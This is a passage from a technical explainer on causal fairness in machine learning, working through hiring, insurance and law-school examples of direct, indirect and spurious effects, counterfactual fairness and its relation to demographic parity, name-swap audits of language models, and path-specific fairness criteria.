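| The 12 men | 7 (supplied) | 5 (observed) |
| All 24 | 12 | 9 |

The total effect is 12/24 − 9/24 = 1/8 in favour of women. Four applicants would get a job only as a woman, and one only as a man. The average effect is 1/12 among the women and 1/6 among the men.

The answer depends on the supplied outcomes. If all 12 men would have been hired if they had been women, and none of the women would have been hired if they had been men, the effect would be +1/2. In the opposite case, it would be −1/2. The hiring records alone are consistent with any value in between.

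Estimating the effect without supplied outcomes requires assumptions about who can stand in for whom. Suppose women and men who apply for the same type of job are alike in everything else that affects hiring. For jobs with flexible hours, the firm hires 2 of 8 women and 1 of 4 men, so the difference is zero. For jobs with fixed hours, it hires 3 of 4 women and 4 of 8 men, a difference of 1/4. Half of all applicants apply for each type, so the average effect is

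½ × 0 + ½ × ¼ = 1/8

Reweighting gives the same result. Women make up a third of the applicants for fixed-hours jobs, so each woman who applied for one counts three times. They make up two thirds of the applicants for flexible jobs, so each woman who applied for one counts one and a half times. The 12 women then represent all 24 applicants. Three women were hired for fixed-hours jobs and two for flexible jobs, so the weighted number hired is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 12. The same calculation for men gives 9.

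The method also requires that some women and some men apply for each type of job, since otherwise there would be nobody to compare the other group with. It further requires that one applicant's result not depend on the gender of the others. This assumption is doubtful when a firm has a fixed number of vacancies, because hiring one person then means rejecting another.

Makhlouf and colleagues call their estimate perfect because it matches the figure from the supplied outcomes. The match is partly luck, because the errors for flexible and fixed hours cancel in the average. The supplied outcomes give effects of 1/12 for flexible hours and 1/6 for fixed hours, whereas the estimates are 0 and 1/4.

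### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Adjusting for job type in this way treats it as a confounder. But the example supposes that women choose flexible hours for family reasons, which would make job type a mediator. If nothing confounds gender and hiring, the total effect equals the observed gap, which is zero.

This zero is the result of two large effects that cancel out. The firm hires 5 of the 12 men. If it treated them as it treats women but they applied for the same jobs as before, it would hire a quarter of the 4 who want flexible hours and three quarters of the 8 who want fixed hours, or 7 in all. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore +2/12, or about 17 percentage points. If the men also applied for the jobs that women apply for, 8 would want flexible hours and 4 would want fixed hours, and the firm would again hire 5. The change in job type therefore lowers their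 hiring rate by the same 17 points.

The order of the steps matters. The natural indirect effect, as defined above, moves the men to women's job types while the firm still treats them as men. It would then hire 4 of them, so this effect is only −1/12, and adding it to the direct effect does not give zero. The reason is that flexible hours reduce a woman's chance of a job by 50 points but a man's by only 25. The exact rule is

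TE = NDE − (indirect effect of the reverse change)

The reverse change switches people from women's job types to men's while the firm still treats them as women, which raises their hiring rate by 1/6. The total is 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. In linear models, such as the equations for the test score, the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

### A formula for the observed gap

Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim extended this kind of decomposition to confounding in 2018. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes their measures as a way to explain an observed disparity by its direct, indirect and spurious paths. The formula starts with one group as it is and turns it into the other in three steps. Starting with men, the gap E(Y | woman) − E(Y | man) is the sum of

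direct: E(Y_{w,M_m} | man) − E(Y_m | man)

indirect: E(Y_w | man) − E(Y_{w,M_m} | man)

spurious: E(Y_w | woman) − E(Y_w | man)

The direct part changes how the decision-maker treats the men, and the indirect part changes their mediators, so that both are as they would be if the men were women. The spurious part then replaces these men with the actual women. Any remaining difference must come from factors that gender didn't affect. Each intermediate average is added once and subtracted once, so the three parts sum to the difference between the two observed averages. Published versions define the indirect and spurious terms in the reverse direction and therefore subtract them.

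The formula gives the same numbers for the 24 applicants if job type is a confounder. Treating the men as women raises their hiring rate from 5/12 to 7/12, a direct effect of 1/6. Replacing them with the actual women lowers the rate back to 5/12, but this change of −1/6 is now a spurious effect.

Plečko and Bareinboim developed the formula into a family of measures for increasingly narrow groups. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average over everyone, as in their hypothetical start-up, where gender and age share a hidden cause. Among younger applicants, the company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same education, and among older applicants the gap is reversed. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero. For women alone, the direct effect is between 3 and 4 points, because female applicants are younger on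 average. Within each age group, it is 20 points.

Recent work applies the same measures to generative AI. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the direct, indirect and spurious effects for language models. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an ordinary prediction model takes people's attributes, confounders and mediators from the real world and replaces only the final decision. A generative model can replace all of these, so the paper calculates how each replacement changes the three effects.

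### Parity in trained models and real data

The spurious part of a disparity can also cancel an indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that hires accountants by test score. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones, but the female candidates are younger because women tend to leave the profession early. The two differences each change the chance of being hired by about 14 percentage points, in opposite directions, so the company hires women and men at equal rates.

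Training a model to have no gap encourages such cancellations, because the constraint applies only to the sum of the effects. Plečko and Bareinboim study linear models whose coefficients are drawn at random between −1 and 1. They prove that the most accurate linear predictor with zero total variation almost never has direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. They also prove that, for some tolerance, all three effects fall within it in at most a quarter of the models. The theorem does not give the size of this tolerance, so the remaining effects could be small. They conjecture that the problem extends beyond linear models.

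*FairCauseSyn* (2025) reports direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel in real patient data. The direct effect was −0.048, which the paper interprets as a sign of disparate treatment of male patients, and the indirect contribution was +0.047. The spurious contribution was −0.012, leaving an observed gap of −0.012. The uncertainty on that gap was ±0.054, however, so the groups' true rates could still differ.

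In other data, the parts mostly add up. Plečko and Bareinboim analysed the earnings of American government employees in 2018 census data. They treated age, race and nationality as possible confounders, and family status, education and work-related information as mediators.

| Part of the gap between men and women | Dollars a year | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 14,000 | |
| Direct | 9,980 | ±1,049 |
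| Indirect | 5,126 | ±778 |
| Spurious | −1,675 | ±955 |

The three parts add up to about $13,400, close to the observed gap. Subtracting the spurious term, as Plečko and Bareinboim's formula does, would give about $16,800, so they had probably already reversed the term's sign. They take the direct effect as evidence that the employer treated women differently, but it also includes any influence of gender through factors missing from the data. If men negotiated harder over their starting salaries, for example, the resulting difference would count as direct.

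*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the Adult data. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of these points under the assumed graph.

The choice of method can change the sign of an estimate. Makhlouf and colleagues applied several estimators to the German credit data. Matching, which compares each person with similar people of the other gender, indicated discrimination of 0.167 against men, while the other estimators indicated discrimination against women. For the Berkeley admissions data, they report a direct effect of zero. Their matching estimate of the total effect is also zero, but this is because it adjusts for department as if it were a confounder. If sex influences the choice of department and nothing confounds sex and admission, the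 total effect is the whole gap of 14 percentage points.

### When data and a graph are enough

The total effect is easiest to identify (calculate from the data and the graph) when nothing confounds the attribute and the outcome. Intervening on the attribute then gives the same result as observing it, so the total effect equals the total variation.

If a recorded variable C is the only confounder, the analyst can calculate the result of an intervention by the *back-door formula*:

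P(Y_a = 1) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | a, c) × P(c)

The formula weights each value of C by its share of the whole population, as in the teacher-firing calculation and the 24-applicant estimate of 1/8.

Some counterfactuals are identifiable too. In the teacher-firing example, 80 percent of the teachers with high-level classes work in rich neighbourhoods. If these teachers had been given low-level classes, 20.2 percent of them would have been fired (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.01), compared with the actual 5.8 percent.

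A hidden factor that influences both the attribute and the outcome usually makes the total effect impossible to calculate. One exception is a graph in which the attribute affects the outcome only through a recorded mediator that the hidden factor doesn't influence. The analyst can then estimate the attribute's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome, and combine the two. This method, the *front-door criterion*, can't test for direct discrimination because it assumes the attribute has no direct effect on the outcome.

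Splitting the total effect requires more than calculating it. If a hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome, the total effect can still be identifiable while its direct and indirect parts are not. The 24 applicants can show this. Suppose job type is a mediator, and the 12 women and the 12 men each consist of the following types of people:

| People | Apply as women for | Apply as men for | Hired, whatever their gender or job type |
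|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flexible hours | Flexible hours | 1 |
| 4 | Flexible hours | Fixed hours | 1 |
| 4 | Fixed hours | Fixed hours | 3 |

Among the women, 2 of the 8 who apply for flexible hours get jobs, as do 3 of the 4 who apply for fixed hours. Among the men, 1 of the 4 who apply for flexible hours and 4 of the 8 who apply for fixed hours get jobs. These figures are the same as in the original records, but here gender makes no difference to anyone's result. A hidden factor such as experience could make people more likely both to choose fixed hours and to be hired. The direct effect is therefore 1/6 if no such factor exists and could be zero if one does. Data on more applicants with the same hiring rates would not show whether such a factor exists. An analyst can still calculate bounds on the effect, like those for the Berkeley departments, an approach called *partial identification*.

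Plečko and Bareinboim prove that when the data include all the confounders, the total, direct and indirect effects are identifiable for the whole population, for women or men separately, and for people with particular values of the confounders, such as a given age. Apart from trivial cases, these effects are not identifiable for single individuals or for people with particular mediators or outcomes, such as women who studied engineering and were rejected. The analyst has to sort the variables into confounders and mediators, but doesn't need to know which variables within each group influence one another.

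### What each quantity demands

Makhlouf and colleagues rank fairness measures on a ladder devised by Judea Pearl, which runs from observation through intervention to counterfactuals. Measures on higher rungs generally need stronger assumptions.

| Quantity | Rung | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Observation | Records of the attribute and the outcome |
| Total effect | Intervention | An experiment, or a graph that makes the effect identifiable |
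| Total effect and spurious part for one group | Counterfactual | Usually a graph with all confounders of attribute and outcome recorded |
| Natural direct and indirect effects | Counterfactual | Usually also no hidden factor behind both mediator and outcome |
| Effect for one person | Counterfactual | The full structural equations and the person's background factors |

Even unlimited experiments would not in general reveal the natural direct and indirect effects. An experimenter could change the gender on an application and assign the applicant to a type of job. But the direct effect depends on the job the applicant would have chosen if their gender were different, and nobody can observe both choices. The effect for one person is even harder to find, because it requires equations like those used to calculate Maria's 57 percent chance of an interview as a man.

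## Counterfactual fairness and its relation to demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness restricts the last quantity in that table, the attribute's effect on one person. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for everyone with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take.

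U stands for the background factors, such as Maria's U_D and U_T. Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the prediction the structural equations give for someone with those factors and attribute a. The part after the bar describes the actual person, so it is the same on both sides and serves only as evidence about U. For Maria, the chance of an interview is zero on the left and 57 percent on the right, so the hiring model fails the criterion.

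Kusner and colleagues reject a weaker condition that would only equalize the average prediction under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). That condition could hold even if half the people gained from the attribute while the other half lost, much as in the earlier school example.

Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a coin flip satisfies it. A perfect predictor always meets equalized odds but can violate counterfactual fairness. If group membership affects whether people repay loans, for example, a model that predicts repayment without error reproduces that effect in its predictions.

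### Red cars and insurance prices

In the earlier red-car example, predictions from colour alone depended on race, and adding race as an input removed that dependence. Now suppose the insurer charges each driver their expected claims. Half the drivers belong to the group that likes red cars (A = 1), and aggressiveness U has mean zero and variance one in both groups. With invented numbers, liking for red and yearly claims in dollars are

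X = 2A + U

Y = 500 + 100U

A regression on X alone has slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 100/(4 × ¼ + 1) = 50, so the price is 450 + 50X. A regression on both X and A gives 500 + 100(X − 2A). The table compares the prices for a driver of average aggressiveness (U = 0).

| | Liking for red | Expected claims | Price from colour alone | Price from colour and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 2 | $500 | $550 | $500 |
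| Outside the group | 0 | $500 | $450 | $500 |

Pricing by colour alone violates counterfactual fairness because it charges every driver $100 more if they belong to the group than if they don't. The second formula satisfies counterfactual fairness.

Changing only the race entry in a driver's file is a different test. If this driver's entry were changed from 1 to 0 and the liking for red stayed at 2, the second formula would charge $700, because only an aggressive driver outside the group likes red that much. Two drivers who like red equally can therefore pay different prices, $500 and $700, under a counterfactually fair formula.

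Adding race as an input works here because race has no effect on claims. Suppose red cars also cost more to repair, so that each unit of liking for red adds $10 to claims. Claims are then 500 + 110U + 20A, and a regression on both inputs reproduces them exactly, including the extra $20 for the group with A = 1. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about arrest records. If race affects where people live and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods, the predictions of a model given both race and neighbourhood still include race's effect.

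### Three ways to build a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect. They describe three ways to find such variables, each needing stronger assumptions than the one before.

The first is to use only features that the sensitive attribute does not affect. An analyst needs to know which features the attribute affects, but not how. This may leave few features. In the hiring example it would leave none, because gender affects both degree subject and test score.

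The second approach is to infer hidden background factors. The analyst uses expert knowledge to propose the factors and specifies a probability model linking them to the features. The algorithm draws several plausible values of the factors for each person in the training data, then trains the predictor on these values. For a new person, it averages the predictions over that person's plausible values.

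This averaging can bring back the attribute's influence. Suppose the hiring firm wants to select applicants by their inclination towards engineering, 1 − U_D, which has the same distribution for women and men. An applicant's degree and gender narrow this inclination only to a range, and the midpoint of that range is the best estimate.

| | Engineering degree | Humanities degree |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.85 | 0.35 |
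| Men | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A woman whose true inclination is 0.5 studies humanities and gets an estimate of 0.35. Had she been a man, she would have studied engineering and got an estimate of 0.65. If the firm interviewed everyone with an estimate above 0.5, it would interview 30 percent of women and 70 percent of men, just as if it had selected on degree. Even the best estimate of inclination is therefore an unfair basis for the decision, although the true inclination would be a fair one.

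The third way is to assume a deterministic model and use its residuals. Each feature is then the sum of a part explained by its causes and a residual specific to the person, which the analyst can calculate exactly. For example, Maria's residual on the test is U_T = 6. This keeps more information than the second way, but it assumes that the residual would be the same if the person's attribute were different. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not in general confirm such equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

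### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried the second and third ways on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from earlier college grades and admission test score, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes.

They assumed that race and sex affect college grades, test scores and first-year grades, so they could not build a model using only unaffected features. For the second way, they added a hidden factor called knowledge, which influences all three and is independent of race and sex. For the third, they predicted college grades and test scores from race and sex and kept the residuals. They trained each model on 80 percent of the students and measured its error on the rest.

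| Model | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Residuals | Residuals of grades and test score | 0.918 |
| Hidden factor | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are 5 to 6 percent larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues don't report the error from predicting the same grade for everyone, so the table doesn't show how much predictive power the fair models retain.

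They also tested the first two models for counterfactual fairness by simulating students from the hidden-factor model and changing their race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, the full model's more than the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the estimated effects of sex on grades and test scores were weak. The simulation assumes the causal model is correct, so it can't test whether it is.

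### The cost in accuracy

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They assume that the attribute is independent of the background factors and that a person's features and attribute determine those factors exactly. The best fair prediction is then a weighted average of two predictions from the best unrestricted model, one for the person as they are and one for their counterfactual version with all features updated. The weights are the two groups' shares of the population. Compared with the unrestricted model, the mean squared error rises by

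Var(A) × the average over U of (E(Y | U, A = 1) − E(Y | U, A = 0))²

In the version of the insurance example where red cars cost more to repair, the best fair price is 510 + 110U. It overcharges drivers outside the group by $10 and undercharges those inside by $10. The formula gives ¼ × 20² = 100, the square of that $10 error.

Analysts have to estimate the counterfactual features. If those estimates are off by at most ε and the unrestricted prediction changes by at most L per unit change in the features, the attribute's remaining effect is at most Lε on average. Using simulated data on law students, with gender as the attribute, Zhou and colleagues tested a version that also trains on estimated counterfactuals. It had lower error and a smaller remaining gender effect than two earlier counterfactual methods.

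*CAFP* (2026) proposes averaging a model's outputs over both values of the sensitive attribute while leaving the other features unchanged. This requires no causal model, but it can make a fair model unfair. Averaging the fair insurance formula, 500 + 100(X − 2A), gives 400 + 100X, so the average driver would pay $600 inside the group and $400 outside it. The method is safe when the attribute affects none of the other inputs.

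An analyst who is unsure of the causal graph can repeat the test under several graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty and counts how many people's predictions switch in each direction when their attribute changes.

### The claim that it is basically demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal modelling behind counterfactual fairness achieves little more than demographic parity, a simple group criterion. They offer a proof in each direction.

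Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of the sensitive attribute. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, the predictions for group a would have the same distribution if its members belonged to group a′. Because the background factors are distributed alike in both groups, that counterfactual distribution is also the actual distribution of predictions in group a′. The two groups therefore have the same distribution of predictions, as demographic parity requires.

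The proof of the other direction starts with any predictor that meets demographic parity and treats its output as the person's background factor. A new predictor returns that factor unchanged. Changing the sensitive attribute doesn't change the factor, so the prediction stays the same.

Rosenblatt and Witter then used the law-school data to compare three models based on Kusner and colleagues' levels with two simple benchmarks. The first benchmark measures how many standard deviations a person's prediction is above or below their group's average, then places it the same number above or below the overall average. The second does the same with percentiles. The researchers used a statistical test to check whether predictions tended to rank higher in some of the four groups formed by race and sex.

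| Method | Error | Consistent with parity |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | No |
| Omitting race and sex | 0.933 | No |
| Hidden factor | 0.936 | Yes |
| Residuals | 0.908 | No |
| Standard-deviation benchmark | 0.919 | Yes |
| Percentile benchmark | 0.921 | Yes |

The benchmarks clearly beat the hidden-factor model. They beat the residual model only if its failure on the parity test counts against it, because its error is lower than either benchmark's. The model without race and sex stands in for Kusner and colleagues' first method, which had no usable features here. They did not propose this model, and it is the "unaware" model that they criticise.

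The residual model's equations imply that the residuals are independent of race and sex, but Rosenblatt and Witter found that they are not. The equations therefore don't fit the data, and predictions based on them may not be counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter also object that the causal methods reorder people within a group, whereas the benchmarks keep the full model's order. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that this is expected when grades are hard to predict and the methods use different information. In his own check, a full regression's order also matched the order of students' actual grades poorly.

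### Two coins

Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, accepts the first proof for simple causal graphs but rejects the second. A simple example shows why demographic parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness. Let the attribute A and a background factor U be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A feature X is 1 when A and U differ, and an employer hires everyone with X = 1.

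| A | U | Outcome | Outcome with the other A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No job | Job |
| 0 | 1 | Job | No job |
| 1 | 0 | Job | No job |
| 1 | 1 | No job | Job |

The employer hires half of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. Yet every decision would be reversed if the person's attribute were different. Since A and X together determine U, each person who gets a job has a hiring probability of one under their actual attribute and zero under the other, while counterfactual fairness requires the two probabilities to be equal.

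Now suppose that X is a separate coin flip that A doesn't affect. The employer's records would look the same, with every combination of A and X equally common, but the same hiring rule would be counterfactually fair. Even an experiment that assigned A at random couldn't distinguish the two cases, because half of each group would get jobs in both. Rosenblatt and Witter in effect choose the second case in their second proof. They acknowledge other researchers' earlier theorem that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is given, and say that they consider a setting where they can choose the model. Silva objects that calling a mathematical construct a background factor doesn't make it a real one.

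The coin example also shows a gap in the definition of counterfactual fairness. If the records did not reveal U, each person would have a 50% chance of a job under either value of A, so the rule would pass even though every decision still depended on A. Rosenblatt and Witter use a rule of this kind as an example of counterfactual fairness. The rule fails a stricter version mentioned by Kusner and colleagues, which requires the predictions under the two values of A to be equal with probability one. They prefer the original version, partly because it is unclear whether adding independent random noise to a prediction is unfair.

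Silva's own example resembles the standard-deviation benchmark. Suppose the scores a person would get as a woman and as a man are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. Measuring each score in standard deviations from the group's average ensures demographic parity. It also ensures counterfactual fairness if ρ is 1, because everyone would then keep their relative position. If ρ is 0.5, a woman who scores two standard deviations above the women's average would be expected to score only one standard deviation above the men's average as a man. We can't estimate ρ from data because nobody can observe both scores for the same person.

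### When counterfactual fairness implies parity

The first proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything the prediction ultimately depends on. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley case if nothing confounds sex, department and admission. Under that assumption, the 14-point gap across the six largest departments is evidence that admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if the committees treated women and men alike, because the criterion also counts the effect of sex on the choice of department.

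The implication fails when the predictor uses a feature that is correlated with the attribute but not affected by it. In the earlier example of an employer known for treating women badly, all the female applicants but only half the male ones were persistent. If the employer hired exactly the persistent applicants, it would hire all the women and half the men. This rule is counterfactually fair because gender doesn't affect persistence, but it violates demographic parity.

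In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) study predictors that rely only on the part of the features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect. For these predictors, counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity if no path in the causal graph makes that part statistically dependent on the attribute. Anthis and Veitch derive similar conditions for other group criteria, including predictive parity.

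The predictor must also have access to the background factors themselves. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes counterfactual fairness as a counterfactual analogue of parity when the observed data determine these factors uniquely. The estimates of inclination towards engineering don't meet this condition, and a cut-off applied to them produced interview rates of 30 and 70 percent.

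Under the causal model in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people with the same value of a variable calculated from their features and sensitive attribute. Analysts can then use existing methods for enforcing parity.

### Swapping names in prompts to language models

Most audits of language models use a simpler counterfactual. The auditor submits the same résumé twice, changing only the name or stated gender, and compares the answers. This measures the direct effect of the cue on the answer. Kusner and colleagues interpret such experiments as interventions on the perception of race, which is only one aspect of race.

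A swap can therefore make a model that violates counterfactual fairness look fair, or one that satisfies it look unfair. It would show no gender effect in the model that rejected Maria. In the insurance example, the unfair formula would pass because it doesn't use race, and the fair one would fail because its price changes by $200.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles per model that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. The 13 models released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

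Many individual changes don't show up in these averages. A small Llama model had the largest gap in favour of Black names. It gave the two profiles different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, but most of these differences cancelled out. Some may be due to the particular names rather than race, since each pair used different names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also looked at individual cases, using nearly a million résumé summaries, and found that swapping names had rare but consequential effects.

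In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked, usually described the request as a test for bias. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran also caution that names are a weak signal of race and carry associations with social class.

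The result of a swap also depends on which cues the auditor changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate salaries for 300 résumés. They separately varied the applicant's name, title and pronouns, and stereotyped wording such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The table shows how much the male version of each cue changed the estimate when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

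| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

Changing only the name, title and pronouns would have revealed no significant difference in GPT-4o-mini. If gender influences how applicants describe themselves, their wording is an affected feature, and a name swap misses its contribution. But Keita and colleagues chose the wording themselves, so their results don't show how large that contribution is for real applicants.

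Removing names doesn't remove all cues to demographic identity either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine language models inferred applicants' demographic identity from the prose of anonymized résumés.

Sensitive attributes can also affect education and work experience. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) argue in *PopResume* that inserting names into fixed résumés breaks the link between demographic groups and qualifications. They instead generated 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and places of residence vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do in the American workforce. They then estimated direct and indirect effects on models' suitability scores in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In six combinations, both effects were detectable but had opposite signs, and the total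 effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Yu and colleagues also found direct effects in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumés did not state gender or race. The résumé is a model's only input, so these effects must come from something in it. The names are one likely source, because the analysis may have grouped them into categories too broad to capture all the information they carry.

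## Deciding which causal paths are unfair

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the sensitive attribute on a decision, including the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions through applicants' choice of department. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider this too strict because they regard that effect as fair, although departments may have discouraged women from applying.

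Whether a path is fair can also depend on the job. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine a construction agency where gender can affect hiring in three ways: directly, through an applicant's number of children, and through a test of physical strength. They would forbid the first two effects and allow the third, because the work requires strength. An accounting firm could not justify the same test on those grounds. A causal graph can show which paths exist, but not which are fair. According to *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), deciding which are fair will generally require input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public.

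### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues approach this choice by labelling variables. They call a variable *resolving* if the sensitive attribute influences it in an acceptable way. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if the attribute can affect it along a causal path that contains no resolving variable.

How strict this criterion is depends on which variables count as resolving. If none do, the attribute must not affect the prediction at all, which is a causal analogue of demographic parity. If only the true label does, the attribute can affect the prediction only through the label, which is a causal analogue of equalized odds. Neither is identical to its statistical counterpart, because a common cause can still make the attribute and the prediction correlate.

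A *proxy* is a variable that the attribute influences and that people consider an unacceptable ground for the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. A prediction shows *potential proxy discrimination* if a causal path from the attribute reaches it through a proxy. Effects along different paths may cancel, however, so a second definition concerns the overall effect. A prediction shows no *proxy discrimination* based on a proxy Z if setting Z to different values leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

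P(Ŷ | do(Z = z)) = P(Ŷ | do(Z = z′)), for all z and z′

This definition requires intervening on the proxy rather than on race or sex, which nobody can assign. For example, an employer can change the name on an application.

The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" correspond to two default viewpoints. Under the skeptic viewpoint, as Kilbertus and colleagues call it, every path from the attribute to the prediction is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Makhlouf and colleagues give a hiring example in which education is a resolving variable and a hobby that hints at gender is a proxy. Under both viewpoints, the path through education is acceptable and the path through the hobby is not. The viewpoints differ on unlabelled variables, such as the distance an applicant lives from work. Taken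 literally, the benevolent viewpoint even allows direct use of the attribute, unless the recorded attribute is also labelled a proxy.

### Cancelling a proxy's influence

An employer that leaves a proxy out of its model may still use features that the proxy affects. Kilbertus and colleagues explain how to remove this influence when all the relationships are linear. Let A be 1 for members of an immigrant group and 0 for everyone else. Z is the number of hours a week that an applicant speaks a foreign language at home, and X is the applicant's score on an English vocabulary test. With invented numbers, the equations are

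Z = 5 + 20A + N_Z

X = 80 − 5A − 0.5Z + N_X

Ŷ = λ_Z Z + λ_X X

N_Z and N_X are independent background factors that average zero, and the employer chooses the weights λ_Z and λ_X. Suppose the employer regards home language as a proxy. Setting Z to a value z and substituting the equation for X gives

Ŷ = (λ_Z − 0.5λ_X)z + λ_X(80 − 5A + N_X)

The value z drops out only if λ_Z = 0.5λ_X. In general, if one unit of the proxy changes the feature by β, here −0.5, the weight on the proxy must be

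λ_Z = −λ_X β

If the test has a weight of 1, the employer adds half a point for every hour to make up for the half point that each hour takes off the test score. A model without the hours as an input would not correct for that loss. Omitting a proxy removes its effect on the prediction only if the proxy affects none of the remaining features.

The employer also has to estimate β correctly. Regressing test scores on hours alone would give the wrong value, because group membership affects both. If half the applicants are members and N_Z has a variance of 25, the slope is −0.7 instead of −0.5. An employer using this slope would add 0.7 points for each hour, so each extra hour would raise the prediction by 0.2 points. Including group membership in the regression gives the right value, as long as nothing else influences both hours and scores.

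Now suppose the job is writing in English, and the employer treats home language as a resolving variable. The skeptic then objects only to the five points that members lose for other reasons. A model that receives group membership can add those points back. Without that input, the obvious remedy is to ignore the test, which also discards the part of the score the employer considers justified.

The table shows the average predictions when the test has a weight of 1.

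| Prediction | Members | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score alone | 62.5 | 77.5 | 15 |
| Home language as a proxy: add 0.5 points per hour | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Home language as a resolving variable: add 5 points for members | 67.5 | 77.5 | 10 |

The first correction removes the ten points and keeps the five, while the second does the opposite. Both depend on the assumed equations because, by Theorem 1, unresolved discrimination can't in general be detected from group statistics.

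### Judging paths instead of variables

A label covers every path through a variable, which is sometimes too coarse. In the earlier hiring equations, gender affects the test score through the verbal section and through degree subject. Someone might accept one effect and object to the other, although both pass through the test score. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* considers a similar graph, in which the attribute may influence a feature through a second feature but not directly.

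A path-specific effect isolates such a route by changing the attribute along chosen paths only. If π is the set of unfair paths, the effect of changing the attribute from a to a′ along them is

PSE = P(Ŷ = 1, with a′ along π and a along all other paths) − P(Ŷ = 1, with a along all paths)

*Path-specific counterfactual fairness* requires this effect to be zero for each person, given that person's observed features. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this condition becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if π contains every causal path.

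Maria, the applicant with a humanities degree, scored 70 on the test and needed a model score of 75 for an interview. If only the path through the verbal section is unfair, the comparison keeps her degree and removes her four-point advantage. Her test score would be 66, so she would be rejected either way, and the model meets the fairness criterion in her case. If only the paths through degree subject are unfair, she keeps the four points but has a 57 percent chance of having studied engineering. If she had, her test score would be 80 and her model score 85, and she would get an interview, so the model fails the criterion.

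Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging every path tedious in practice and think that proxies and resolving variables cover most relevant cases.

### Constraining the model during training

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths and limit it during training. They look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the actual one in which the unfair effect stays within chosen limits. In practice, they choose the model parameters that make the training data most probable, subject to

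lower limit ≤ estimated unfair effect ≤ upper limit

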